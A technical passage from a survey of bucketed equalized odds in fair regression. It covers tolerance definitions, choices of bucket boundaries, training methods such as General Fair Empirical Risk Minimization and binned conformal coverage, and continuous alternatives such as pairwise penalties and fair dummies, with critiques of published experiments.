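No real model will satisfy the condition perfectly, so an auditor needs to say how far off it is. For each group a and bucket k, define the *distribution function*

F_{a,k}(t) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a, q(Y) = k),

which is the share of that group's members in that bucket whose predictions are at most t. A model satisfies bucketed equalized odds with tolerance ε if

|F_{a,k}(t) − F_{b,k}(t)| ≤ ε, for every pair of groups a and b, every bucket k and every t.

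Suppose that in the middle bucket, 30% of women and 18% of men have predicted salaries of at most $52,000, and no other threshold gives a larger difference. The gap for that bucket is 0.12. If a lender approves everyone whose predicted salary is above any given cut-off, its approval rates for women and men in this bucket will differ by at most 12 percentage points. When ε = 0, the definition reduces to the original one, because a distribution function determines the whole distribution.

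Ritov and colleagues define approximate conditional parity for any measure of distance between distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two distribution functions. For the one-bucket case, *Fair Regression* also sets a tolerance at each threshold, but it compares each group with the whole population, so two groups that are each within ε of the population can differ by up to 2ε.

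With the tolerance, a nearly perfect model counts as nearly fair, which the exact condition does not guarantee. The earlier model that is $1 too low for every woman and $1 too high for every man fails the exact condition completely. But if a bucket runs from $50,000 to $60,000 and both women's and men's salaries are spread evenly across it, the distribution functions of the model's predictions for the two groups are the same curve shifted by $2. The largest gap between them is 2/10,000, or 0.0002.

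Wang and colleagues prefer total variation distance because they consider the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance insensitive to differences in the tails. Total variation distance is never smaller, and can be much larger, because it covers every event and not only those of the form "the prediction is at most t". In the earlier example with predictions of $58,000 for women and $48,000 or $68,000 for men, it is 1, while the largest gap between distribution functions is 0.5. But a difference confined to the top 1% of predictions is small by either measure. Total variation distance also brings back the problem of unique values when predictions are real-valued, because two samples with no predictions in common have a total variation distance of 1 even if they come from the same distribution. Distribution functions don't have this problem, which is a good reason to use them here.

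The tolerance must hold in every bucket. If an auditor averaged the gaps over ten buckets, a gap of 0.5 in one bucket and no gap in the others would give an average of 0.05.

### Where the boundaries come from

*Fixed-width* buckets divide the label's range into equal intervals, such as $10,000 each. They are easy to explain, and a $9,000 difference within a bucket means the same thing at the top of the range as at the bottom. But the highest salary buckets may contain almost nobody. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) splits its conditioning variable into equal-width intervals and limits their number so that each cell typically has at least ten samples.

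If the label already has meaningful thresholds, such as pass marks, tax bands or the income limits for a benefit, it makes sense to use them. Oneto and colleagues have these *application-driven* buckets in mind. The moral argument for buckets is strongest here, because somebody has to say why the differences inside each bucket don't matter. That person might choose badly, and the buckets might not hold enough people.

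*Quantile buckets* avoid having too few people in any bucket by putting an equal number in each. With ten buckets, 10% of people earn less than the first salary boundary, 20% earn less than the second, and so on. The quantiles usually come from the *pooled* label, which combines all groups. Each bucket then holds a tenth of the people, but not necessarily a tenth of the women. In a sample of 1,000, the top bucket might contain 92 men and 8 women.

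Quantile buckets also vary in width. The middle ones may span a few thousand dollars, while the top one runs from a comfortable professional salary to the highest salary in the data. Differences within that top bucket are hard to dismiss as unimportant. The boundaries also depend on who else is in the data. If a company hires a hundred executives, an existing employee's comparison group may change even though her salary and prediction stay the same.

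### Equal salary or equal rank

An auditor could instead compute quantiles *within each group*, and compare the top tenth of women with the top tenth of men. This produces a different kind of condition.

Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, with women's salaries spread evenly from $30,000 to $70,000 and men's from $50,000 to $90,000. The pooled median is $60,000, so with two pooled buckets, a woman and a man who each earn $65,000 are both in the upper bucket. The median is $50,000 for women and $70,000 for men. With two within-group buckets, the same woman is in the upper half of women and is compared with men who earn $70,000 or more, while the same man is in the lower half of men and is compared with women who earn less than $50,000.

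Pooled quantile buckets contain people with similar outcomes, while within-group quantile buckets contain people with similar ranks in their own groups. Within-group buckets don't fit the definition of bucketed equalized odds because they depend on group membership as well as Y, so two people with the same salary can be in different buckets.

They also bring statistical parity in through the back door. Let R be a person's within-group bucket. By construction, each group has a share 1/K of its members in every bucket. If Ŷ ⊥ A | R, then

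P(Ŷ ∈ S | A = a) = (1/K) · [P(Ŷ ∈ S | R = 1) + … + P(Ŷ ∈ S | R = K)],

which is the same for every group. So the within-group condition implies statistical parity for every K, and a perfect prediction fails it badly in the example. In the upper half, the women's true salaries all lie below $70,000 and the men's all lie above it, so the gap between the distribution functions is 1.

An auditor might want to condition on rank within each group instead of on the label itself. Oneto and Chiappa argue that equalized odds is the wrong criterion if the protected attribute has an unfair causal influence on the label. If women's salaries are lower only because of discrimination, a woman's rank among women may be a better guide to what she should earn than her actual salary. But that is a strong assumption about why salaries differ, and an auditor who makes it should state it instead of presenting the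 result as a form of equalized odds.

*Fair quantile regression* (2019) describes a related condition for models that estimate quantiles, such as the salary that only 10% of people with a given set of attributes exceed. The condition puts people in two buckets, depending on whether their true label is above or below the *true* quantile for people with their attributes, so the cut-off varies with the attributes. The paper presents this as an analogue of equalized odds but focuses on a different notion, which compares the groups' average quantiles.

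### More buckets do not make a stricter condition

With pooled or fixed boundaries, a larger K does not always give a stricter criterion, so increasing K does not move the criterion steadily from statistical parity towards exact equalized odds.

Take two salary buckets, low and high, and a model that predicts either a high or a low salary. It predicts "high" for 20% of the people in the low bucket and 80% of those in the high bucket, and these rates are the same for women and men. The condition therefore holds with K = 2. But 70% of the men are in the high bucket, and only 30% of the women. The overall rates of "high" predictions are:

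- Men: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
- Women: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

With K = 1 the condition fails by 24 percentage points.

It can also hold with one bucket and fail with more, as it does for Model 2 in the first section. Wang and colleagues found a milder case in real data when they split the *Adult* data set into ten equal-sized salary bins. They used prediction intervals from an existing method designed to give women and men equal coverage overall, but coverage for the two groups differed considerably in the lowest and highest bins.

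Ritov and colleagues illustrate the same point with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, with departments as the buckets. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. After adjusting for department, researchers found a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to more competitive departments.

The same thing can happen between any two values of K, because merging two buckets raises the same issue as merging all of them. A model that passes with four buckets may fail with two and with eight, which gives anyone who wants a particular result some freedom to pick a K that produces it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can game a fairness condition by choosing what to condition on, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or law officers. Bucket boundaries need the same protection, so an auditor should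 fix them before looking at the predictions.

### When parity and equalized odds hold together

The 24-point gap follows from a general formula. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proves that when a two-class model satisfies equalized odds,

gap in predicted rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in actual rates.

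Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24. The proof is to write each group's overall rate as a weighted average of the two shared rates, as above, and subtract.

Statistical parity requires the left side to be zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. Either the groups have the same share of people in the high bucket, or the model predicts "high" equally often for high and low earners, which makes its predictions useless for telling them apart. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the second case. A third of a bank's older applicants repay their mortgages on time, but only a tenth of its younger ones do. The bank's model marks 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers as eligible in both groups. It satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but so would choosing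 30% of applicants at random.

A small tolerance doesn't help much. McNamara also allows each group's true and false positive rates to differ from the overall rates by a proportion of up to δ. With the numbers above, the gap in predicted rates must then lie between 0.24 − δ and 0.24 + δ. Parity would therefore need a δ of at least 0.24, which would allow true positive rates of 61% for one group and 99% for the other.

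With three or more buckets the conflict is less strict. The following invented model satisfies the bucketed condition with K = 3, because the rate in each bucket is the same for women and men:

| Salary bucket | Rate of "high" predictions | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The overall rate is 0.5 for both sexes, so parity also holds, even though the predictions are informative and women and men have different salary distributions. Men are more often at the extremes, but their extra high earners and extra low earners cancel out in the overall rate.

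This contradicts a theorem of Wang and colleagues. They state that if the label depends on the protected attribute and coverage depends on the label, then coverage can't be independent of the attribute both overall and given the label. But one step in their proof is valid only when the label has two values. The second column of the table is a counterexample if we read it as the share of people whose intervals cover their labels.

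For a model that predicts actual salaries, however, the cancellation would have to happen at every threshold, so the predictions for middle earners would have to be distributed like an even mixture of those for low and high earners. This would be odd, since we would expect most middle earners to get middling predictions.

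## Training and adjusting models with bucketed labels

Bucketed equalized odds requires women and men in the same salary bucket to have the same distribution of predictions, which is awkward to build into training. Most published methods instead equalize one number per bucket, such as the average prediction or an error rate. A model can meet these weaker requirements and still violate bucketed equalized odds, so it matters which number a method equalizes.

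### Hits in the right bucket

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. In 2019, Oneto and colleagues added a bucketed fairness constraint and called the result General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization.

The user supplies one grid that divides the label into K buckets and another that divides the protected attribute into Q groups, so the attribute can be a number such as age or income. For sex, Q = 2. Together the grids sort people into K × Q cells, such as women in the third salary bucket.

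The method has two fairness definitions. The first uses what we can call the *hit rate* of each cell:

H(k, q) = P(Ŷ is in bucket k | Y is in bucket k, A is in group q).

A model is *ε-general fair* if

(1/KQ²) · Σ |H(k, p) − H(k, q)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over every bucket k and every ordered pair of groups p and q.

With two classes and one bucket for each, the hit rates are the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, so ε = 0 gives classical equalized odds. More generally, any model that satisfies bucketed equalized odds has equal hit rates, because whether a prediction is in bucket k depends only on the prediction. The converse does not always hold.

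With K = 1, the single bucket contains every possible prediction, so every hit rate is 1 and every model passes, including the earlier one that predicts $1 for every woman and $1 million for every man. Unlike bucketed equalized odds, this definition therefore doesn't reduce to statistical parity at K = 1.

With three or more buckets, the definition doesn't restrict which wrong buckets the model predicts. Suppose a model places 60% of middle earners of each sex in the middle bucket, but places the remaining women in the low bucket and the remaining men in the high one. The hit rates are equal, but the model favours men. Oneto and colleagues describe the definition as requiring predictions to be "equally distributed" across groups, which is true with two buckets but not with three or more.

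With two groups, the formula gives half the average gap in hit rates across buckets, so the result can be small even when one bucket has a large gap.

### Equal losses in each bucket

The second definition replaces each cell's hit rate with an average loss, E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)]. The user chooses ℓ, which may differ between buckets. If ℓ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this definition is equivalent to the first.

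With a single bucket (K = 1), the constraint's meaning depends on the loss. Oneto and colleagues list equal average predictions as a special case without naming the loss, which must be the prediction itself, ℓ = Ŷ. This condition is weaker than statistical parity because it allows predictions that are equal on average but more spread out for men. If the loss is instead the signed error, ℓ = Ŷ − Y, the groups must have equal average errors. When men earn $10,000 more than women on average, the model must then predict $10,000 more for men on average, which the equal-predictions condition would forbid.

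One loss per bucket can't capture the whole distribution of a real-valued prediction. A developer could approximate that distribution by imposing the constraint for many losses, each equal to 1 if the prediction is at most some threshold t and 0 otherwise, but that would multiply the number of constraints.

### The training problem and its guarantee

The method minimizes the average loss over all people while keeping the sum of the gaps between cells at or below ε. The sum here omits the factor 1/KQ². The true averages are unknown, so the algorithm uses sample averages and a sample tolerance ε̂.

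The accompanying theorem relies on a quantity B(δ, n). With probability at least 1 − δ, no model under consideration has a sample average that is further than B(δ, n) from its true average, given n people. For suitable kernel models, B shrinks like 1/√n. If the developer sets ε̂ slightly above ε, by an amount that depends on the B of each cell, then with probability at least 1 − δ both of these hold:

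- The trained model's average loss exceeds that of the best fair model by at most 2B(δ′, n).
- Its true sum of gaps is at most ε + 2 Σ B(δ′, n_cell).

Here δ′ = δ/(4KQ² + 2), and n_cell is the number of people in a cell. The last sum runs over the cells in each pair the constraint compares. The proof first ensures that all the sample averages are accurate simultaneously. The best fair model then meets the loosened sample constraint, so the trained model's training loss must be no higher than the best fair model's. The trained model's sample gaps must also be close to its true gaps.

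On a fixed grid, enough data therefore leads to a model that is nearly as accurate as the best model satisfying the bucketed fairness requirement, and that nearly satisfies the requirement itself. Oneto and colleagues add that the bound shrinks like 1/√n because K and Q are at most n, but that isn't sufficient, since the average bucket contains one person if K = n. The rate holds if the grid stays fixed while the sample grows.

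The fairness bound is loose for realistic samples. The Communities and Crime data have about 100 communities per cell when split into ten buckets and two groups. If B were exactly 1/√100 = 0.1, the second bound would limit the sum of hit-rate gaps to ε + 12, when that sum can't exceed 20 anyway.

### From hits to averages

Each prediction counts as either a hit or a miss, so the hit rate jumps when a prediction crosses a bucket boundary. These jumps make the training problem *non-convex*, which means an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Oneto and colleagues therefore replace hits with the signed error Ŷ − Y, which changes smoothly.

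In the kernel version, a function φ turns each person's record z into a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these, ⟨w, φ(z)⟩. If u(k, q) is the average feature list in a cell, then the average prediction in that cell is ⟨w, u(k, q)⟩. The constraint becomes

Σ |⟨w, u(k, p) − u(k, q)⟩| ≤ ε̂.

With ε̂ = 0 and two groups, the constraint becomes K linear equations, one for each bucket. Each equation requires women and men in that bucket to have the same average prediction in the training data. Solving the problem requires only the similarity between each pair of people, which the kernel supplies, so the computer never has to write out an infinite list of features.

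The kernel constraint omits the label, so it compares average predictions rather than the average errors that a constraint on Ŷ − Y would compare. If men in the top bucket earn $180,000 on average and women earn $150,000, equal average errors would require a $30,000 gap between the average predictions, but the kernel constraint requires those averages to be equal. Omitting the label brings the method closer to bucketed equalized odds, which also implies equal average predictions, but it rules out a perfect model.

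Equal averages don't guarantee equal hit rates. Oneto and colleagues state that the approximation is good if the two sums of gaps differ by at most a small amount Δ̂. This condition nearly restates the goal, so the case for the approximation depends on the measured values of Δ̂, which they report as between 0.02 and 0.04. However, the gap in hit rates is a probability, while the gap in averages has the units of the label, so measuring salaries in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change Δ̂.

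### Crime rates and student grades

Oneto and colleagues split Communities and Crime by the percentage of Black residents into a group of 970 communities with an average scaled crime rate of 0.35 and a group of 1,024 with an average of 0.13. Their second data set covers 5,000 students who enrolled at the University of Genoa in 2017–2018. The task is to predict a student's average grade after one semester from 35 attributes, with sex as the protected attribute.

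These are the results on held-out data for a kernel model that doesn't use the protected attribute to make predictions, with K = 10 and ε̂ = 0. Error is the mean absolute percentage error, and unfairness is the score based on hit rates.

| Training | Crime: error | Crime: unfairness | Students: error | Students: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 0.18 | 12.2% | 0.19 |
| Ordinary, with settings chosen for fairness | 8.9% | 0.17 | 13.7% | 0.12 |
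| Bucket constraint, with settings chosen for fairness | 9.0% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.06 |

The middle row uses no constraint and comes from picking the least unfair of the training settings whose error is close to the lowest. On the student data, this selection accounts for more than half of the total reduction in unfairness. On the crime data, nearly all of the reduction comes from the constraint. The unfairness scores have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05.

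The tolerance ε̂ has to be very tight. When Oneto and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.01, unfairness on the crime data returned to 0.17, the same as without the constraint. They also tried student income as the protected attribute, divided into the university's five official tuition bands. In that test, the constraint reduced unfairness from 0.16 to 0.04 and raised the error from 15.9% to 17.8%.

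The percentage errors for crime are hard to interpret because they divide by the label, and the scaled crime rates start at 0.00, where the error is infinite or undefined. Oneto and colleagues do not explain how they handled communities with a rate of 0.00.

### Unfairness scores on different grids

They also varied K, keeping ε̂ = 0:

| Buckets | Crime: error | Crime: unfairness | Students: error | Students: unfairness |
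|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0% | 0.14 | 13.7% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 9.0% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 14.8% | 0.04 | 22.4% | 0.03 |

The published table gives the student score for five buckets as ".010", which looks like a misprint for 0.10. Oneto and colleagues conclude that a larger K makes the model fairer and less accurate. Accuracy clearly falls, but the scores don't establish that fairness improves, because they measure something different in each row.

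Hits are rarer when the buckets are narrower. For example, a model might hit for 50% of women and 40% of men in each of five buckets, a gap of 0.10. If each bucket is split into four, and the predictions that hit are spread evenly across the four parts regardless of where the person's label falls, the hit rates drop to 12.5% and 10%. The gap drops to 0.025, a factor of four, although the model is the same. The reported drop from 0.14 to 0.04 is similar, a factor of 3.5.

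This assumes that the score is an average over buckets. The formula printed with the experiments is a plain sum, which would cancel the effect because there are four times as many buckets. However, the published scores are almost certainly averages. A sum of 0.11 would mean an average gap of about half a percentage point, which is implausibly small. With ten-fold cross-validation, each held-out set has about ten communities per cell, so a single community changes a hit rate by about ten points. With so few communities, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.08 if both groups had a true hit rate of 30%, so the 0.11 in the first table may be mostly noise.

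A model can also lower its unfairness score by becoming less accurate. If it predicts the same crime rate everywhere, both groups have a hit rate of 1 in one bucket and 0 in all the others, so its unfairness is zero. The jump in error at K = 20 is consistent with a shift toward constant predictions. A fair comparison would score all three models and an unconstrained model on the same bucket grid, but the study has no unconstrained results for 5 or 20 buckets.

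Accuracy collapses between 10 and 20 buckets, probably in part because of the number of exact equations the model has to satisfy. The linear student model, whose error rose from 24.2% to 35.7%, has to satisfy 20 of them with 35 attributes. Small cells make this worse, because ε̂ = 0 forces the model to match sample averages that may come from only a few people. How small the cells were depends on the bucket boundaries, which Oneto and colleagues do not report.

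### Quantile buckets as stand-in classes

Han and colleagues adapt classification methods by dividing labels into equal-sized buckets and treating the bucket number as a *proxy label*. During training, they still use the real label to measure prediction error, and use the proxy label only to decide which people to compare with each other.

One of the adapted methods adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

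λ · Σ |MSE(k, a) − MSE(k)|,

where MSE(k, a) is the mean squared error for group a in bucket k, MSE(k) is the error for the whole bucket, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is close to the second definition of Oneto and colleagues with squared error as the loss, and it has an obvious blind spot. A model that is $5,000 too low for every woman and $5,000 too high for every man has equal squared errors, so the penalty is zero.

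Other methods reweight the training data so that a small cell counts as much as a large one, or change how often training draws from each cell.

The regression task was to predict the emotional tone of a Facebook post. The dataset had 2,883 posts, 51% of them by men, and Han and colleagues divided the labels into four buckets. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and label, and fairness by how similar this correlation was for male and female authors. The best score on both measures is 100. Ordinary training scored 63.4 for correlation and 85.2 for fairness. The four methods that use the buckets scored between 63.7 and 68.3 for correlation, but between 84.7 and 85.2 for fairness, no better than ordinary training.

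The best result came from *iterative null-space projection*, which repeatedly finds and removes a direction in the model's internal features that reveals the author's sex. It reached a correlation of 70.5 and a fairness score of 88.5. Han and colleagues say this method does not use the target class, so its success is not evidence that proxy labels work. They conclude that existing methods can substantially improve fairness in regression, but only one method did so in these results.

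Correlation may be a misleading measure here, because the correlation for women doesn't change if the model subtracts a constant from every woman's prediction. On a second task, predicting how excited a post sounds, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. Null-space projection had the largest gap in correlation (0.09, against 0.06 for ordinary training) but the smallest gap in mean absolute error (0.03, against 0.08).

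Downsampling, which discards posts until each bucket has equal numbers of men and women, failed on that task, with a correlation of 0.00. Han and colleagues blame very uneven cell sizes. That explanation fits poorly with four equal-sized buckets and a nearly even split of male and female authors, so a training failure seems at least as likely.

### Equal coverage within label bins

Adjusting a finished model is harder because a person's bucket depends on their label, which is unknown when the model makes a prediction. Wang and colleagues found a way around this for prediction intervals. Their condition, *Equal Opportunity of Coverage*, requires equal coverage across groups for people with the same label. It also requires the intervals to cover a set share of the whole population, such as 90%.

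The Binned Fair Quantile Regression algorithm builds on *conformal prediction*, which uses a second sample, the calibration data, to correct a model's intervals. For each person in that sample, it computes how far the true label lies outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the label is inside. If 90% of these distances are at most $3,000, widening every interval by $3,000 at each end gives about 90% coverage.

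The binned version works as follows.

1. Divide the calibration labels into M bins with equal numbers of people, and choose a target coverage β for each bin so that the targets average 90%.
2. For each group in each bin, find the widening that achieves the bin's target. Women and men in the same bin share a target but usually need different widenings.
3. For a new person, consider each bin in turn. Widen the interval by the amount for that person's group in that bin, and keep only the part inside the bin.
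4. Join the parts from all the bins.

Suppose the model's interval for a woman is $48,000–$66,000, and the widenings for women are $1,000 in the $40,000–$50,000 bin, −$1,000 in the $50,000–$60,000 bin and $4,000 in the $60,000–$75,000 bin. The three resulting parts are $47,000–$50,000, $50,000–$60,000 and $60,000–$70,000, which join into $47,000–$70,000. If the middle widening were −$6,000, the middle part would be $54,000–$60,000, leaving a gap between $50,000 and $54,000. A variant of the algorithm fills such gaps.

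Whichever bin her salary is really in, the algorithm has used the right widening for it. This gives a guarantee that needs no smoothness assumption, only that the calibration data and the new person are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same population. For a cell with n calibration people,

β ≤ P(covered | group, bin) ≤ β + 1/(n + 1).

With 92 men and 8 women in the top bin, the groups' coverage can therefore differ by at most 1/9, or 11 percentage points. But this guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. With 100 people in a cell and a target of 90%, the coverage from a single sample will typically be about three points off. The proof also treats the targets as fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm tunes them on the calibration data to make the intervals narrow. It lowers coverage in bins where high coverage requires much wider intervals and raises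 it in bins where slightly wider intervals are enough.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the Adult data, with salary as the label and sex as the attribute, and on a medical survey, with health care use as the label and race as the attribute. They used 20 bins and 100 random splits of the data. The gap is the difference in coverage between groups, in percentage points, averaged over the bins.

| Method | Adult: gap | Adult: width | Medical: gap | Medical: width |
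|---|---|---|---|---|
| One widening for everyone | 5.01 | $94,000 | 6.47 | 32.1 |
| One widening per group | 4.97 | $94,000 | 6.54 | 32.1 |
| Label-conditional coverage, ignoring group | 3.91 | $160,000 | 5.29 | 160.7 |
| Interval endpoints equalized across groups | 3.57 | $147,000 | 0.94 | 36.6 |
| Binned method | 3.05 | $92,000 | 3.99 | 23.1 |
| Binned method, holes filled | 2.90 | $94,000 | 3.04 | 24.0 |

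The second row shows the binned method with a single bin, which barely changes the gap on either data set. The binned method reduces the gap by about 40% on Adult without widening the intervals. But on the medical data, a method that doesn't use label bins achieves a much smaller gap than the binned method, with wider intervals. It equalizes the distribution of the interval endpoints across groups, a form of statistical parity. It also had the smallest gap on simulated data (0.19 points, against 3.82 for the binned method), but there it covered only 71% of a group whose labels were random and about 94% of the others.

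Equal coverage is a much weaker requirement than equal predictions. Suppose that, among people who earn $60,000, a model gives every woman the interval $45,000–$63,000 and every man the interval $57,000–$75,000. Both intervals contain the true income, so coverage is equal, even though the men's interval is $12,000 higher. The method also requires each new person's protected attribute, which the law may forbid a lender to use. The constraint of Oneto and colleagues requires it only during training.

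### Later work

Most of the later work on binned labels concerns prediction intervals. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) calibrates intervals separately in each label bin, without protected groups. In its simulation, intervals from ordinary quantile regression covered the intended 90% of cases overall, but 82% in the lowest and highest quarters of the label and 98% in the middle two. Using more bins made coverage more even, though it could still vary within a bin. The software package *pintervals* (2026) implements the method. In its example on voter turnout, the method brings coverage closer to the target in each bin.

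Li and Zhou (2025), in *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, apply Equal Opportunity of Coverage to models that estimate how depressed someone is from video or audio. However, their version of the condition leaves out the label and requires only that women and men have equal coverage overall, the older condition that Wang and colleagues set out to improve on. The algorithm does use equal-sized label bins, but it requires each group's coverage to reach the target only on average over the bins, so women can have lower coverage than men among the severely depressed if they have higher coverage in other bins. If women are more common in some bins than in others, that average also isn't their overall coverage.

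*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) conditions on the true label by bounding the gap in coverage between groups within each true class. It handles discrete labels, so a developer would first have to bucket a real-valued label such as salary.

Some evidence also counts against equal coverage as a goal. In experiments reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), people made decisions with the help of prediction sets, which are lists of plausible classes, and equalizing coverage across groups made the outcomes less fair. The proposed explanation is that groups for whom prediction is hard need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets are less helpful. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites these experiments and argues that fairness should concern the decisions people make rather than coverage, which is a property of an intermediate tool. The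 experiments tested only classification and overall coverage by group, so they don't show what happens when coverage is equal within label bins. But the same problem could arise there, because the binned method also gives wider intervals to the group that is harder to predict.

The nearest recent method for adjusting the predictions themselves is in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, which equalizes the groups' whole distributions instead of their averages. Within each bucket, it finds a person's percentile among their own group's predictions, then replaces their prediction with a weighted average of all the groups' predictions at that percentile. If a woman's prediction is at the 30th percentile for women in her bucket, and the 30th percentiles are $52,000 for women and $56,000 for men, then with equal weights her new prediction is $54,000. The developer can blend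 the old and new predictions to trade some fairness for accuracy.

The method buckets a variable that is available at prediction time, not the label. Bucketing by label would achieve bucketed equalized odds almost directly, but a lender would then need to know an applicant's true salary to correct the prediction of that salary. Taking a union over bins works for intervals but has no obvious equivalent for a single number, so a developer would have to impose the condition during training instead.

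Few studies directly compare bucketed and continuous methods. Xi and Yu adapt reweighting to real-valued labels by estimating densities instead of counting people in buckets. They report better results on equalized odds than earlier fair-regression methods at similar accuracy. Their survey of those earlier methods omits General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization, proxy labels and binned coverage.

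## The case for keeping the label continuous

Sorting salaries into buckets discards information. The auditor ignores differences within a bucket and never compares people whose salaries fall just either side of a boundary. Narrower buckets would contain more similar salaries but fewer people. Xi and Yu also object that somebody has to choose the bucket boundaries, which may add settings to tune by hand.

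In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) consider a related setting, where predictions must be independent of the protected attribute given a legitimate feature such as income. They warn that if a developer splits the data by income level and enforces statistical parity within each level, the model may perform poorly when the levels contain little data. Romano and colleagues describe a similar problem with testing, where standard tests for categorical data have power at realistic sample sizes only if there are very few categories.

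The alternative to bucketing is to estimate how predictions depend on the protected attribute across the whole label range, so that the auditor can use data on people who earn $60,000 or $63,000 to judge what happens at $61,350. Because of the impossibility theorem, this requires an assumption about how similar those people are. Every method of this kind therefore has a setting or an assumption that serves the same purpose as the bucket width.

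### Weighting pairs by how close their labels are

Berk and colleagues compare every woman with every man and give each pair a weight d, which is larger when their salaries are closer. They propose two penalties for real-valued labels:

- individual penalty = average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²
- group penalty = [average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)]²

Both averages run over all pairs of a woman i and a man j. Training minimizes the squared error plus λ times one of the penalties, and a larger λ gives fairness more weight.

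This is a soft form of bucketing. If d were 1 for two people in the same bucket and 0 for every other pair, only comparisons within buckets would count. If d were the same for every pair, the group penalty would compare the average predictions for women and men, with no conditioning on the label.

The rate at which the weight d falls as two labels move apart therefore replaces the bucket width. Berk and colleagues scale the label to have a standard deviation of 1 and use d = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²) for all their real-valued data sets. If salaries have a standard deviation of $40,000, two people whose salaries differ by $20,000 get a weight of 0.78, and two whose salaries differ by $40,000 still get 0.37. This comparison is much looser than a $10,000 bucket. As a result, even a perfect model can incur a penalty if men earn more than women, because the man in a heavily weighted pair will tend to have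 the higher salary.

The group penalty allows violations at different salaries to cancel. A model that favours men at low salaries and women at high ones can have a group penalty of zero. The individual penalty prevents this, but it also penalizes models that satisfy exact equalized odds. If predictions for people who earn $60,000 have a standard deviation of $8,000 in both groups, the average squared difference between a woman's prediction and a man's is 2 × 8,000², or 128 million. The penalty can only reach zero at that salary if everyone who earns it gets the same prediction.

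Berk and colleagues also define a *hybrid* penalty, but only for two-class labels. It averages the differences separately for each label, squares each average and adds the squares. Overvaluing one woman can then offset overvaluing one man only if they share a label. Using K salary buckets instead of two classes would penalize the gap between women's and men's average predictions in each bucket, much like the kernel constraint of Oneto and colleagues.

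The experiments used far fewer pairs than the formulas suggest. The Communities and Crime data set has about 401,000 pairs of communities from different groups, but Berk and colleagues sampled only 454 because using more didn't substantially improve the results. Reducing the penalty raised the error steadily on this data set but only mildly on one about prison sentences.

Any model that predicts the same value for everyone has a penalty of zero, and the trained models approach such a model as λ grows. Steinberg and colleagues saw this in a linear model trained on the crime data with the group penalty. The model came closer to equalized odds partly because all its predictions moved towards the average.

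### Drawing substitute attributes

Romano and colleagues keep each person's salary and prediction but replace their sex with a random draw. If 30% of people who earn $150,000 are women, each person at that salary is labeled a woman with probability 0.3. The substitute Ã comes from the distribution of A given Y. The draw doesn't depend on the prediction, so Ŷ ⊥ Ã | Y holds by construction. They call these substitutes *fair dummies*.

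A model satisfies exact equalized odds if and only if the real triples (Ŷ, A, Y) have the same distribution as the substitute triples (Ŷ, Ã, Y). This turns a question about conditional independence into a comparison of two samples, for which statisticians have many tools.

The test works as follows.

1. Split the test data in two. On the first part, fit a model that predicts Ŷ from sex and salary.
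2. On the second part, compute this model's mean squared error, t*.
3. Replace the real sexes in the second part with fair dummies and compute the error again. Repeat this M times.
4. The p-value is (1 + the number of dummy errors that are at most t*) / (M + 1).

If knowing people's real sex helps to predict Ŷ, then t* will be lower than almost all the dummy errors and the p-value will be small. (The published formula has the inequality the other way round, which would give the worst violations a p-value near 1. This must be a misprint, since the reported results fit the version above.)

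The p-value is valid at any sample size if the auditor knows the distribution of A given Y. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because an auditor who knew that distribution would also know about any code hidden in the digits. Romano and colleagues estimate the distribution with *kernel density estimation*, which replaces each data point with a small bump and adds up the bumps. They apply this to the salaries of each group, then use Bayes' rule to get the share of women at each salary. The width of the bumps, called the *bandwidth*, replaces the bucket width. Because the distribution is estimated, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

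Estimating the share of women at each salary is still better than having to estimate how predictions behave at each salary. The share doesn't depend on the model, so an auditor could estimate it from a large pay survey of the same population. It can also change smoothly with salary, whereas shuffling sexes within a bucket assumes that the share is constant across the bucket.

Romano and colleagues add a training penalty for any difference between the real and substitute triples. They train a second neural network to distinguish the two kinds of triple, and they train the prediction model to make them harder to distinguish. Because this kind of training is unstable, they also penalize the difference between the predictions' covariance with the real attribute and their covariance with the substitutes.

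In Romano and colleagues' simulated example with a 90% majority, the penalty raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.452. The minority's error fell from 4.96 to 3.07, but the majority's rose from 1.79 to 3.35, so the overall error rose from 2.29 to 3.33. Their second simulation suggests that much of the increase in error can come from withholding the protected attribute from the model. In that simulation, the penalty raised the overall error by 18% when the model couldn't use the attribute and by 4% when it could.

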